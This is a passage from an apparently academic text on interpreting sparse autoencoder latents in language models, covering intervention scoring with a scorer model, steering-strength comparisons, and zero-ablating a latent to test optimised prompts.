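None of these tests shows what a feature does to the model's output. For that, researchers have to change its activation. Paulo and colleagues add a latent's direction to the model's activations while the model continues a piece of text, then ask whether an explanation fits the continuation. A third model, the scorer, reads each continuation and estimates the probability of the explanation $z$. The intervention score is

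$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the change}) - \log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

For example, if the scorer gives the explanation "words about reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after normal text and 1 in 50 after the changed text, the difference in log probability is $\ln 20$, or about 3.0. A very strong change could make the model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare changes of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's probabilities for the next token.

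At equal strength, the effects of SAE latents were easier to explain than those of random directions. Some latents that scored badly on detection or fuzzing had effects that were easy to describe. One made Gemma 2 9B write words about reputation, although the texts that activated it had no simple property in common. Optimised prompts for such a latent could look like nonsense even if the search had worked perfectly. Cardoso and colleagues therefore showed their raters the three most likely next tokens after each prompt. Rating the same prompts with and without these tokens would show for how many latents raters need them.

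The same method can test an optimised prompt in two ways. The first is to write an explanation from the prompt and compare it with the effect of strengthening the latent on ordinary text. If they disagree, the explanation may still be right about the latent's inputs, because a latent can respond to one thing and promote another. The second is to run the model on the prompt with the latent's activation set to zero. Paulo and colleagues describe how to do this without disturbing the rest of the computation, by decoding the SAE's latents with the chosen one switched off and then adding back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the model's predictions change, the latent affects how the model continues that prompt. Otherwise, the latent has little influence on the continuation, even though the prompt activates it strongly.
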